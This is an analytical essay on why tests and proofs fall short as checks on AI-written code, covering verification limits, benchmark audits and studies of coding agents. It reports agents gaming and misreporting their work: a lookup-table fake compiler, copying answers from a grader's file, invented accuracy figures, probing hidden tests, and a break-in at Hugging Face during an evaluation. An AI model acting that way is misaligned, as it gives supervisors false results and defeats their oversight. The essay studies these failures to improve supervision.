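Some software has to fail far less often than once in 1,000 runs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, concludes that reliability cannot feasibly be quantified for systems such as aircraft controls, which may be allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

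Butler and Finelli then looked at two ways around the problem. One is to use the history of a program's repairs to predict how reliable it will become. In an experiment with six programs, the chance that the first program failed on a given input fell from 98 percent after one repair to less than 0.1 percent after six. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of such figures and extended it. Even if the trend held indefinitely, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs from that program to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

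The other way is to have three teams write the program separately, run all three versions, and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough for a life-critical system takes as much testing as before. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which a team could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and infer a failure rate several hundred times lower than the true one.

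They found an exception for a program that receives one input a month and that a tester can try ten times a second, which needs only about 16 days of testing for the same target. Modern computing extends this exception to some faster systems. If 10,000 copies each ran a thousand times faster than real time, the 114 years would shrink to about six weeks. But the inputs would then have to come from a simulation, and the result would depend on whether the simulation included the odd conditions in which such systems fail.

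### What a tool can learn from the program's text

Dijkstra's answer was to look inside the program. *Structured programming*, which also contains the remark about bugs, argues that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. One might naturally hope for a tool that reads any program and reports whether it is correct.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given semantic property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. A semantic property depends on what a program does when it runs rather than on how it is written. For example, returning the right price is a semantic property, while containing the word *discount* is not.

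The proof, like Wentworth's counterexample, relies on the impossibility of deciding whether programs halt. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program is a correct discount function. Take any program *A* and any input *i*, and write a new program that first runs *A* on *i*, discards the result and then calculates the discount correctly. If *A* halts on *i*, the new program is a correct discount function. If *A* runs forever, the new program never reaches the calculation. Running the tool on the new program would therefore determine whether *A* halts on *i*, which no algorithm can do in general.

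Useful tools are possible despite Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a single algorithm that handles all programs, but it doesn't stop anyone from proving a particular program correct. A tool can also give up some accuracy, as type checkers do when they reject some harmless programs. Programs with a finite number of possible states fall outside the theorem. And programmers can supply extra information with their code, up to a full proof, which the tool then only has to check.

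### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

Tests can go wrong for ordinary reasons, well before Rice's theorem matters. Some of the best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard benchmark for coding agents. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a bug report from a real Python project and the project's code from before the repair. The model's repair counts as working if it passes tests the model hasn't seen. The tasks had already been checked unusually carefully, with three software engineers separately reviewing each of the 1,699 candidates from which the 500 were selected.

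OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second audit. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. At least 59.4 percent had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for an improvement to a diagramming tool tried to import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used a different one failed immediately.

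In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide, checking for behavior the task had not requested. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that repaired three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed and faulty tests are a common cause of failure. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, which is still a high rate for tests that experts had already screened.

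OpenAI also found that models could pass for the wrong reason. Every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions from memory. One problem required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Many of the faults were again tests that rejected good work. But human reviewers judged that in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. An automated review put this share at 4.1 percent, and the difference suggests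 that overly lenient tests are hard to spot. Engineers have a reason to look into a task when a model fails it, but usually not when it passes.

A direct way to find bad code that passes its tests is to show it to the project's maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, from five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68 percent of these. METR scored the models relative to that rate, so a model with 34 percent approval would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

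Some of these refusals concerned style or the project's conventions, which tests aren't meant to check. In other cases the maintainers found that the change broke other code or did not fix the reported bug, even though it had passed the tests. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also about a year old. The 68 percent figure means that expert reviewers refused nearly a third of the changes that the projects had accepted.

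METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often tests reject good work, but they asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether a test could reject some correct solution, while METR asked whether tests had wrongly rejected the particular changes it reviewed. METR's maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid changes for only one report. A test that demands a function name the bug report doesn't mention is still faulty, even if every change it has rejected so far was wrong for other reasons.

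Tests of a program's features usually don't check its security. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) gave language models 392 tasks that each required writing the server side of a web application, ran functional tests on the programs, and then attacked those that passed. On average, the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's functionally correct programs. Those models date from early 2025, and current ones may do better. But the share of programs that survive such attacks is only an upper limit on the share that are secure, because the testers may not have thought of every attack.

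### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which states in a logical language what must be true of the result for every permitted input. A person or a program writes the proof. A proof checker, which is a program that encodes the rules of logic and the meaning of the programming language, then confirms each step.

Dijkstra gives a small example of a proof that covers every case without running the program. The program starts with two numbers, *r* and *d*, where 0 ≤ *r* < *d*. It halves *d* and then, if the new *d* is no greater than *r*, subtracts it from *r*. The proof shows that 0 ≤ *r* < *d* still holds afterwards.

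1. After the halving, *r* is unchanged and *d* is half its old value, so 0 ≤ *r* < 2*d*.
2. If *d* ≤ *r*, then *d* ≤ *r* < 2*d*. The program subtracts *d* from *r*, which leaves 0 ≤ *r* < *d*.
3. If *d* > *r*, the program leaves *r* alone, and 0 ≤ *r* < *d* holds already.

These few lines cover infinitely many pairs of numbers, but they depend on halving being exact. Many programming languages round down when they divide whole numbers. With *d* = 5 and *r* = 4, halving then gives *d* = 2, the subtraction gives *r* = 2, and *r* is no longer less than *d*. The proof holds for exact division but not for a machine that rounds, so its value depends on how accurately it describes the machine.

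A proof checker is useful because it accepts only steps that follow logically, even if a careless programmer or a dishonest AI wrote the proof. The supervisor has to trust the checker, which can be a fairly small program, and confirm that nobody has turned parts of it off. Coq, a widely used proof assistant, lets users disable some of its safeguards, including the one that requires every recursive function to terminate. With that safeguard off, a few lines are enough to prove a false statement. A companion tool lists the disabled safeguards, but the supervisor has to run it.

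### What seL4 and CompCert cost and achieved

The best-known verified program of substantial size is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives the main figures in *Proof Statistics*. When first completed in 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code. By 2015, after the team had added features and proved more properties, the proof files had grown to about 500,000 lines.

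The whole project took about 25 person-years. Designing and writing the kernel took little more than two of them, and the proof took about 20, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. The team expected a repeat to take less than 10 person-years in total. Checking the code therefore took about nine times as much effort as designing and writing it, contrary to the first premise of the special-case argument.

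The money bought a much stronger result than testing could have. The team found 16 bugs in the C code through tests and student projects before verification of that code began in earnest, and another 144 during verification. The theorem holds for every possible behavior of the programs that run on the kernel, including malicious ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, no input from an attacker can crash the verified code or trap it in an endless loop. Those assumptions include a correct compiler, correct hardware and correct assembly code, and the proof didn't cover the code that starts the kernel.

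Researchers have tested how well such a proof protects against bugs in practice. They spent three years looking for bugs in C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. This included CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. The wrong code in CompCert came from parts that the proof did not cover.

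The result was very different in the verified parts. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes a passage from the same research, which reports that the middle-stage bugs found in all the other compilers were absent from CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. Testing can't show that CompCert has no such errors, but finding none is good evidence of their absence because the same method found them in every other compiler.

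Later versions of CompCert had new but milder bugs. According to a reply to *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, support for a larger integer type in CompCert 2.0 and 2.1 added many new cases, and Csmith found several that the developers had missed. In these cases the compiler stopped with an internal error. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that any code CompCert produces will behave as the source program requires. The theorem still holds when CompCert produces no code, though that may not satisfy the user.

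### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The gap between a theorem and what the user wanted can be much wider than this. Suppose the shop owner asks for a proof that the discount function never charges a customer more than the full price and never charges a negative amount. For a price *p* and a discount *d* between 0 and 100, the agent writes the specification

0 ≤ *f*(*p*, *d*) ≤ *p* for every *p* ≥ 0.

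It then supplies the function *f*(*p*, *d*) = *p*, which always returns the full price, so no customer receives a discount. The proof takes one line, because *p* is at least 0 by assumption and no number is greater than itself. The checker correctly accepts the proof.

The specification does rule out the function that subtracts the percentage as dollars, because a price of 10 and a discount of 20 would give −10. The unit test with the 50-dollar coat would catch both faulty functions. The exact formula, *f*(*p*, *d*) = *p*(1 − *d*/100), would be a better specification, but a function proved to follow it would still apply the discount to sale goods.

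The seL4 team acknowledged this objection, writing that a cynic might say their proof shows only that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They accepted that the proof can't guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. But they argued that the specification is easier to get right than the C code because, in a comparable notation, it is a third of the size and uses simpler concepts. The proof also forced them to examine the kernel closely. During its first stage they made about 300 changes to the specification, about half of them to correct errors in the design or its algorithms.

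### Whether cheap proofs would settle the matter

Language models have begun to take over the work of writing proofs. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave existing models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of a proof automatically, 44 percent in Verus, a similar system for the language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, a proof assistant that leaves more of the steps to the user. For proofs about Dafny programs, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. Most of these programs were far smaller than seL4, but the speed of the improvement is still significant.

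If the trend continues, a proof like seL4's might one day take some computing time instead of 20 person-years. A proof checker has the features that make checking most valuable: it is fast, its result covers every input, and a dishonest author can't sway that result. Someone could reasonably conclude that the first premise, that checking code takes little effort and is nearly conclusive, is about to become true of all software.

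In the vericoding tests, however, each task came with its specification, so the models didn't have to work out what anyone wanted. A supervisor who receives a program, a specification and a proof from an agent no longer needs to read the program or the proof, but does need to read the specification and judge whether it rules out everything harmful and requires everything wanted. If the agent wrote the specification, that judgment is open to the same misreadings that spoiled the discount function. For seL4, writing the abstract specification took about four person-months, twice as long as writing the C code once the design was finished.

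The amount of checking that remains therefore depends on how short and stable the specification can be. Checking is easiest where a reference already exists. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of any source program, so one specification covers every program it translates. Similarly, a company that has an agent rewrite an old system to run faster can use the old system as the reference and require a proof that the new one gives the same answers. The new system would also reproduce the old one's bugs, but the company has already been operating with them.

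General prohibitions can also be worth proving, because people need to write them only once. For example, a program must never read outside its own memory, or never send one customer's records to another. Each of these specifications takes a page or less, and if proofs were easy to produce, they would rule out whole classes of faults that testers now have to find one at a time. A supervisor could require such proofs for all of an agent's code without knowing in detail what the code is for.

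A new product has no reference to copy, and a list of prohibitions does not describe what it should do. Its owner would have to state in logic how every screen should behave, which customers should see which offers and how the site should respond to a failed payment, and then revise the specification whenever the business changed. For many such products this would be about as much work as writing the program, and few owners could read the specification well enough to tell whether it matched what they meant. Many would probably settle for trying the product out, which has the limits that Dijkstra described.

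## What happens when agents work to pass the tests

Reliability estimates such as the rule of three assume that a program's author wasn't aiming at the specific test inputs. A coding agent usually is, because its supervisor asks it to make the tests pass, and it runs them, reads the failures and revises the code until they do.

Suppose the shop owner gives the agent three tests for the discount function. A price of 50 with a 20% discount must give 40, 80 with 25% must give 60, and 100 with 10% must give 90. These tests work well against honest mistakes. The function that subtracts the percentage as dollars passes only the third, and the function that always returns the full price passes none. But an agent could also write a function that returns 40, 60 or 90 for those three pairs of numbers and the full price otherwise. It would pass all three tests and give almost no customer a discount.

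This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure's author intended. Few of the wrong programs that people write by mistake would pass all three tests, but an agent trying to pass them could write any number of wrong programs that do.

An agent can produce faulty code that passes the tests without intending to deceive anyone. If each faulty version has an independent 2 percent chance of passing, an agent that tries 50 of them has a 64 percent chance of reaching one that passes, and it will probably stop there because no test is failing. Training has the same effect on a larger scale because it rewards whatever passes the tests.

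The usual remedy is to hide some tests from the agent so that it can't fit its code to them. If the owner holds back a test in which 70 with a discount of 30 must give 49, the function built around the visible tests returns 70 and fails. The difference between the visible and held-out scores then indicates how much the visible score overstates the code's correctness.

### Visible and held-out scores in SpecBench

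Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on 30 programming tasks in *SpecBench*. In each task, an agent receives a specification and some starter code and has to write a whole program. The reference programs range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common text format for data, to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. They pass every test, so each task is possible.

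Each visible test exercises one feature, and the agent can run these tests as often as its budget allows. The held-out tests combine features. In the database task, visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all of this in one query. The specification tells the agent that users will combine the features, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. If *v*(*c*) is the share of visible tests that a program *c* passes, and *h*(*c*) the share of held-out tests, the gap is

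Δ(*c*) = *v*(*c*) − *h*(*c*).

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source tool OpenCode, which they paired with several other companies' models. An outer search loop repeatedly prompted each agent to improve a program and chose which version to build on. The researchers tried three such loops.

Visible scores were close to the maximum almost everywhere, so they hardly distinguished strong models from weak ones. Held-out scores varied widely. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and held-out scores, but even the strongest models had some gap. Claude Code's was roughly 43 to 48 points under each search method.

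The gap also grew with the size of the reference program. Its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines. A 100-point gap means that a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to interactions between features, which grow in number much faster than the features do. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

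One run on the C compiler task came close to that worst case. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search method discarded the real compiler because it selected programs by their scores on the visible tests.

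Letting the agents take more steps did not reliably help. The typical gap stayed above zero, and the largest gaps often widened. An earlier study by the same team, printed in the appendix, shows a steeper trend. Agents tried to speed up small routines for graphics chips, and the researchers then measured whether the faster routines also sped up the training of a whole AI model. After ten steps, the share of tasks with an improvement on the isolated measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real improvement in training speed. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. Some of this difference may come from honest work with little effect. Doubling the speed of a routine that takes up 1 percent of training time shortens training by only half a percent, which measurement noise can hide.

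### What the gap counts

The rise of 27 points per tenfold increase in code size describes the worst tenth of runs, although the abstract of *SpecBench* attributes a similar rise to the gap in general. Zhao and colleagues report that the average gap also grows, but they don't say how fast. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and they call it a coarse proxy for difficulty. Fewer than ten of the tasks have reference programs of 25,000 lines or more, and some of these have few held-out tests. One of the two database tasks has 11, so a single extra failure widens its gap by nine points.

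Three of the four authors work for Weco AI and also wrote AIDE, one of the search methods compared, so they could have an interest in how it performs. But AIDE's results were mixed. It gave the best held-out scores with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode, and it selected the table of stored outputs over the real compiler.

A more serious problem is that the formula can't distinguish cheating from honest failure. On the database task, agents often wrote the code for joining, grouping and filtering as separate parts with no shared record of which columns existed, so the parts worked individually but failed when combined. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent wasn't deliberately hacking the tests in such cases. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, they found that deliberate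 exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common.

The gap can also be small when the program is bad. A compiler that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests equally, so its gap is zero. Some of the AIDE runs on the compiler task ended this way.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for another project. It has 186,000 lines and passes a standard collection of more than 900 C programs. In SpecBench it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice, when it should have reported an error. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so it could not have exposed the fault. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it is more natural to call it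 a gap in the tests, since a human team that relied on the same collection could have made the same omission.

For a supervisor deciding whether to use a program, it matters less whether the agent cheated or failed to make the parts work together. Either way, a program with a nearly perfect score on the visible tests often didn't work. The first premise of the special-case argument is that checking code gives a nearly conclusive result, and for large programs that isn't true of tests the agent can see. But the gap between test scores and working programs is weak evidence about how willing agents are to cheat.

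### Catching shortcuts directly

Researchers can study that willingness by recording what agents do. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as analyzing logs and processing data, all of which could be solved honestly, and logged every command the models ran and every file they opened. Automatic rules flagged runs in which an agent read the grader's private files, altered the code that measured the result, or made up an intermediate result.

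In one task, an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file where the grader kept the answers and copied them in two steps. In another task, the agent had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, noticed that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short.

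The share of runs with such an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed cases. He still treats the rates as lower bounds because a new kind of exploit might not trigger the rules.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, which removes the need to judge an agent's conduct from its logs. An impossible version of the discount task might ask for 20 percent off but include a test that demands 45 dollars for the 50-dollar coat. Any program that passes must have exploited the test. In the paper's experiments, leading models frequently cheated on such tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. An agent might reasonably read a test that contradicts the specification as a correction,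 so not every pass reflects dishonesty, but a helpful agent would at least report the contradiction.

METR has looked for cheating on much longer tasks, which take people more than eight hours. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, it found that agents had cheated, for example by hacking the evaluation, in at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs. If an agent appeared to succeed on half of such tasks, its real success rate would be 42 percent at most. METR adds that agents faced with hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or exceeded their permissions in order to finish or seem to finish. It also reports that agents do best where progress is easy to verify, so these problems arise in work that is supposedly easy to supervise.

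Agents can cheat so often that evaluators can't reliably measure their abilities. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts, and METR considered neither figure reliable. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, so there is little reason to think that METR exaggerated the problem.

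### Newer models and harder tasks

Developers could respond that cheating is a fault of earlier models that better training will remove, and Thaman's results on a fixed set of tasks partly support this. He also ran harder variants of the tasks, with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and additional hidden checks, but with the same shortcuts available. The table gives the percentage of runs with an exploit for eight of his 13 models.

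| Model | Standard tasks | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Anthropic's later models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both sets, while OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1 and o3, cheated more than GPT-4o. Thaman links the higher rates to training that relies mostly on reinforcement learning. His best evidence is the pair of DeepSeek models, which share a base model but were trained differently afterwards. They differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

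These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in cybersecurity evaluations, where a model has to break into a simulated system by permitted means. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.4 rate is based on 475 runs and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed much of the variation to how companies train their models.

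CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, shows much larger differences between companies. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating probability of 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75 percent for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 percent for Grok. The benchmark covers many kinds of shortcut, so its figures aren't comparable with Thaman's. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce the cheating. METR also believes the prompts in its own setup affect the rates it observes.

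All 13 models Thaman tested had higher rates on the hard variants. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are not statistically significant individually, but the pattern across all 13 models is. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard variants, up from 12 on the standard ones. Thaman concludes that agents take shortcuts when the honest route becomes complicated enough by comparison.

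That would explain why stronger models have smaller gaps in *SpecBench* but cheat more in *ImpossibleBench*. A stronger model can do more of the *SpecBench* work honestly, so it has less need of shortcuts. When no honest solution exists, as in *ImpossibleBench*, its ability helps it find a way around the test instead. As people give agents longer and more difficult work, even strong models will more often face tasks they can't solve honestly.

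An agent's successes are also less trustworthy on harder tasks, even if it cheats no more often. If it cheats its way to a pass on 2 percent of attempts, about one success in 41 is false when it succeeds honestly on 80 percent, and half are false when it succeeds honestly on only 2 percent. METR's 16 percent is a share of apparent successes, the figure a supervisor needs when judging a program that passes, while Thaman's rates are shares of all runs.

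A better-behaved model can offset some of this. In Thaman's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated less on the hard variants than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the standard ones. But those tasks had a 15-minute limit, so the results are weak evidence about work that takes days. A low cheating rate on a fixed benchmark shows how a model behaves only on work of that difficulty, so developers who want to cite it as evidence of safety have to keep making the tasks harder.

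### What held-out tests can and cannot fix

Showing the agent better tests may not be a reliable substitute for hiding some of them. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, some as difficult as the held-out ones. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Better visible tests seem to help mainly when the agent could already combine the features but had no reason to.

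Held-out tests can measure the problem only as long as they stay hidden. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Decoder describes this as an attempt to get a benchmark's solution, while METR's August investigation found that the agents seemed mainly to be working out how the scorer operated.

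Ordinary precautions remove many of these opportunities. Thaman moved the grader's files out of reach, protected the scoring code and added checks on intermediate steps. Across all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. He expects such measures to become less effective as models learn to find subtler exploits.

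Held-out tests also become less reliable as they are used. If the supervisor reports each hidden failure to the agent so that it can repair the program, those tests are no longer hidden. Choosing between programs by their held-out scores can also inflate the winner's score. Suppose 20 programs each have a 60 percent chance of passing any given test, and the supervisor keeps the one that does best on 25 held-out tests. If the results are independent, the winner will score about 78 percent on average, although it is no better than the others. Programs by the same agent tend to fail the same tests, which makes the effect smaller, but a supervisor who wants an accurate score still needs fresh tests after the choice.

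Somebody has to write the held-out tests. SpecBench has an average of 93 per task, compared with 59 visible tests, and each task also has a reference program to show that the tests are fair. A new product starts with none of these. Unfair tests, like those that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, do more harm when they are held out, because the agent can't find out what it has to do to pass them. And if whoever writes the held-out tests shares the agent's mistake about sale goods, the visible and held-out tests will give the same result, and the gap will be zero even though the code is wrong.

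A held-out test also checks only the result. When o3 copied the correct records from the grader's file, the run counted as a success. Thaman had recorded the agent's commands, so he knew it had not done the search.

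## Software too large for people to read

A held-out test can't expose a misunderstanding that the test's author shares with the agent. A colleague who reads the code might notice it, which is one reason teams review changes before accepting them. But more code takes longer to read, and coding agents increase the amount of code much faster than companies can increase the hours available for review. Reviewers must therefore either hurry or leave some of the code unread.

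### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through this change. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. The company paid for coding tools without limiting their use, and it reached the target in the tenth month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

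| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

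For every 100 pull requests the company handled in the earlier period, it later handled about 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to roughly 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more reviewing. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

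AI may not have caused the whole increase in output. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, relative to that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its previous level at the latest level of use. Other methods in the paper give smaller average effects, and developers chose when to start. Reviewers had to read the additional output whatever caused it.

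Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar decline in review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor increased the amount of code they submitted by 183 percent. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of their earlier rate, and to 36 percent for pull requests with signs of AI use. These figures are only suggestive, because fewer comments could also mean that the code needed fewer.

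The evidence on how quickly AI-written pull requests merge is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. At the company, after adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to merge once a person had first reviewed them than others by the same author in the same month. People may give agents simpler tasks in open-source projects, which would explain part of the difference.

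### What a flat revert rate can show

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A rise would have been one sign that the company was shipping worse code. The share of pull requests that merged held fairly steady, slipping from 91 to 85 percent, but He and colleagues give this little weight because a lenient or automated reviewer changes what it takes to merge.

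The revert rate is the share of changes that have a serious fault, *f*, multiplied by the share of those that people notice and undo, *d*. If *f* is 2 percent and *d* is 50 percent, people revert 1 percent of changes. If *f* doubles to 4 percent while *d* halves to 25 percent, the rate is still 1 percent. Reviewers who know the code less well may find it harder to trace a failure to the change that caused it, so *d* could plausibly fall as output grows.

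For obvious failures, *d* is probably close to 1. If unread changes had started crashing the product, engineers would have undone many of them within days, so the flat rate is good evidence against a sudden rise in such failures. It is weak evidence about security holes that no attacker has found yet, or about code that the next programmer won't be able to understand.

Engineers can also repair a fault without undoing the change. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository than a new feature. They couldn't tell whether a given fix touched the same files. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. Without the company's records of reported bugs, they couldn't determine whether the extra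 fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They report no sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Reviewers at this company could have read most of the code if they had spent more time on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project where that was not feasible. Bun, which Sumner created, runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must make sure that each piece of memory is released exactly once. Forgetting to release memory makes a program use more and more of it, and releasing it twice can crash the program. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, so after a move to Rust it would do some of the checking that Bun's reviewers had been doing.

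Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. In May 2026 he had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 do it, with up to about 64 agents working at once, and merged the result after 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a conflict of interest.

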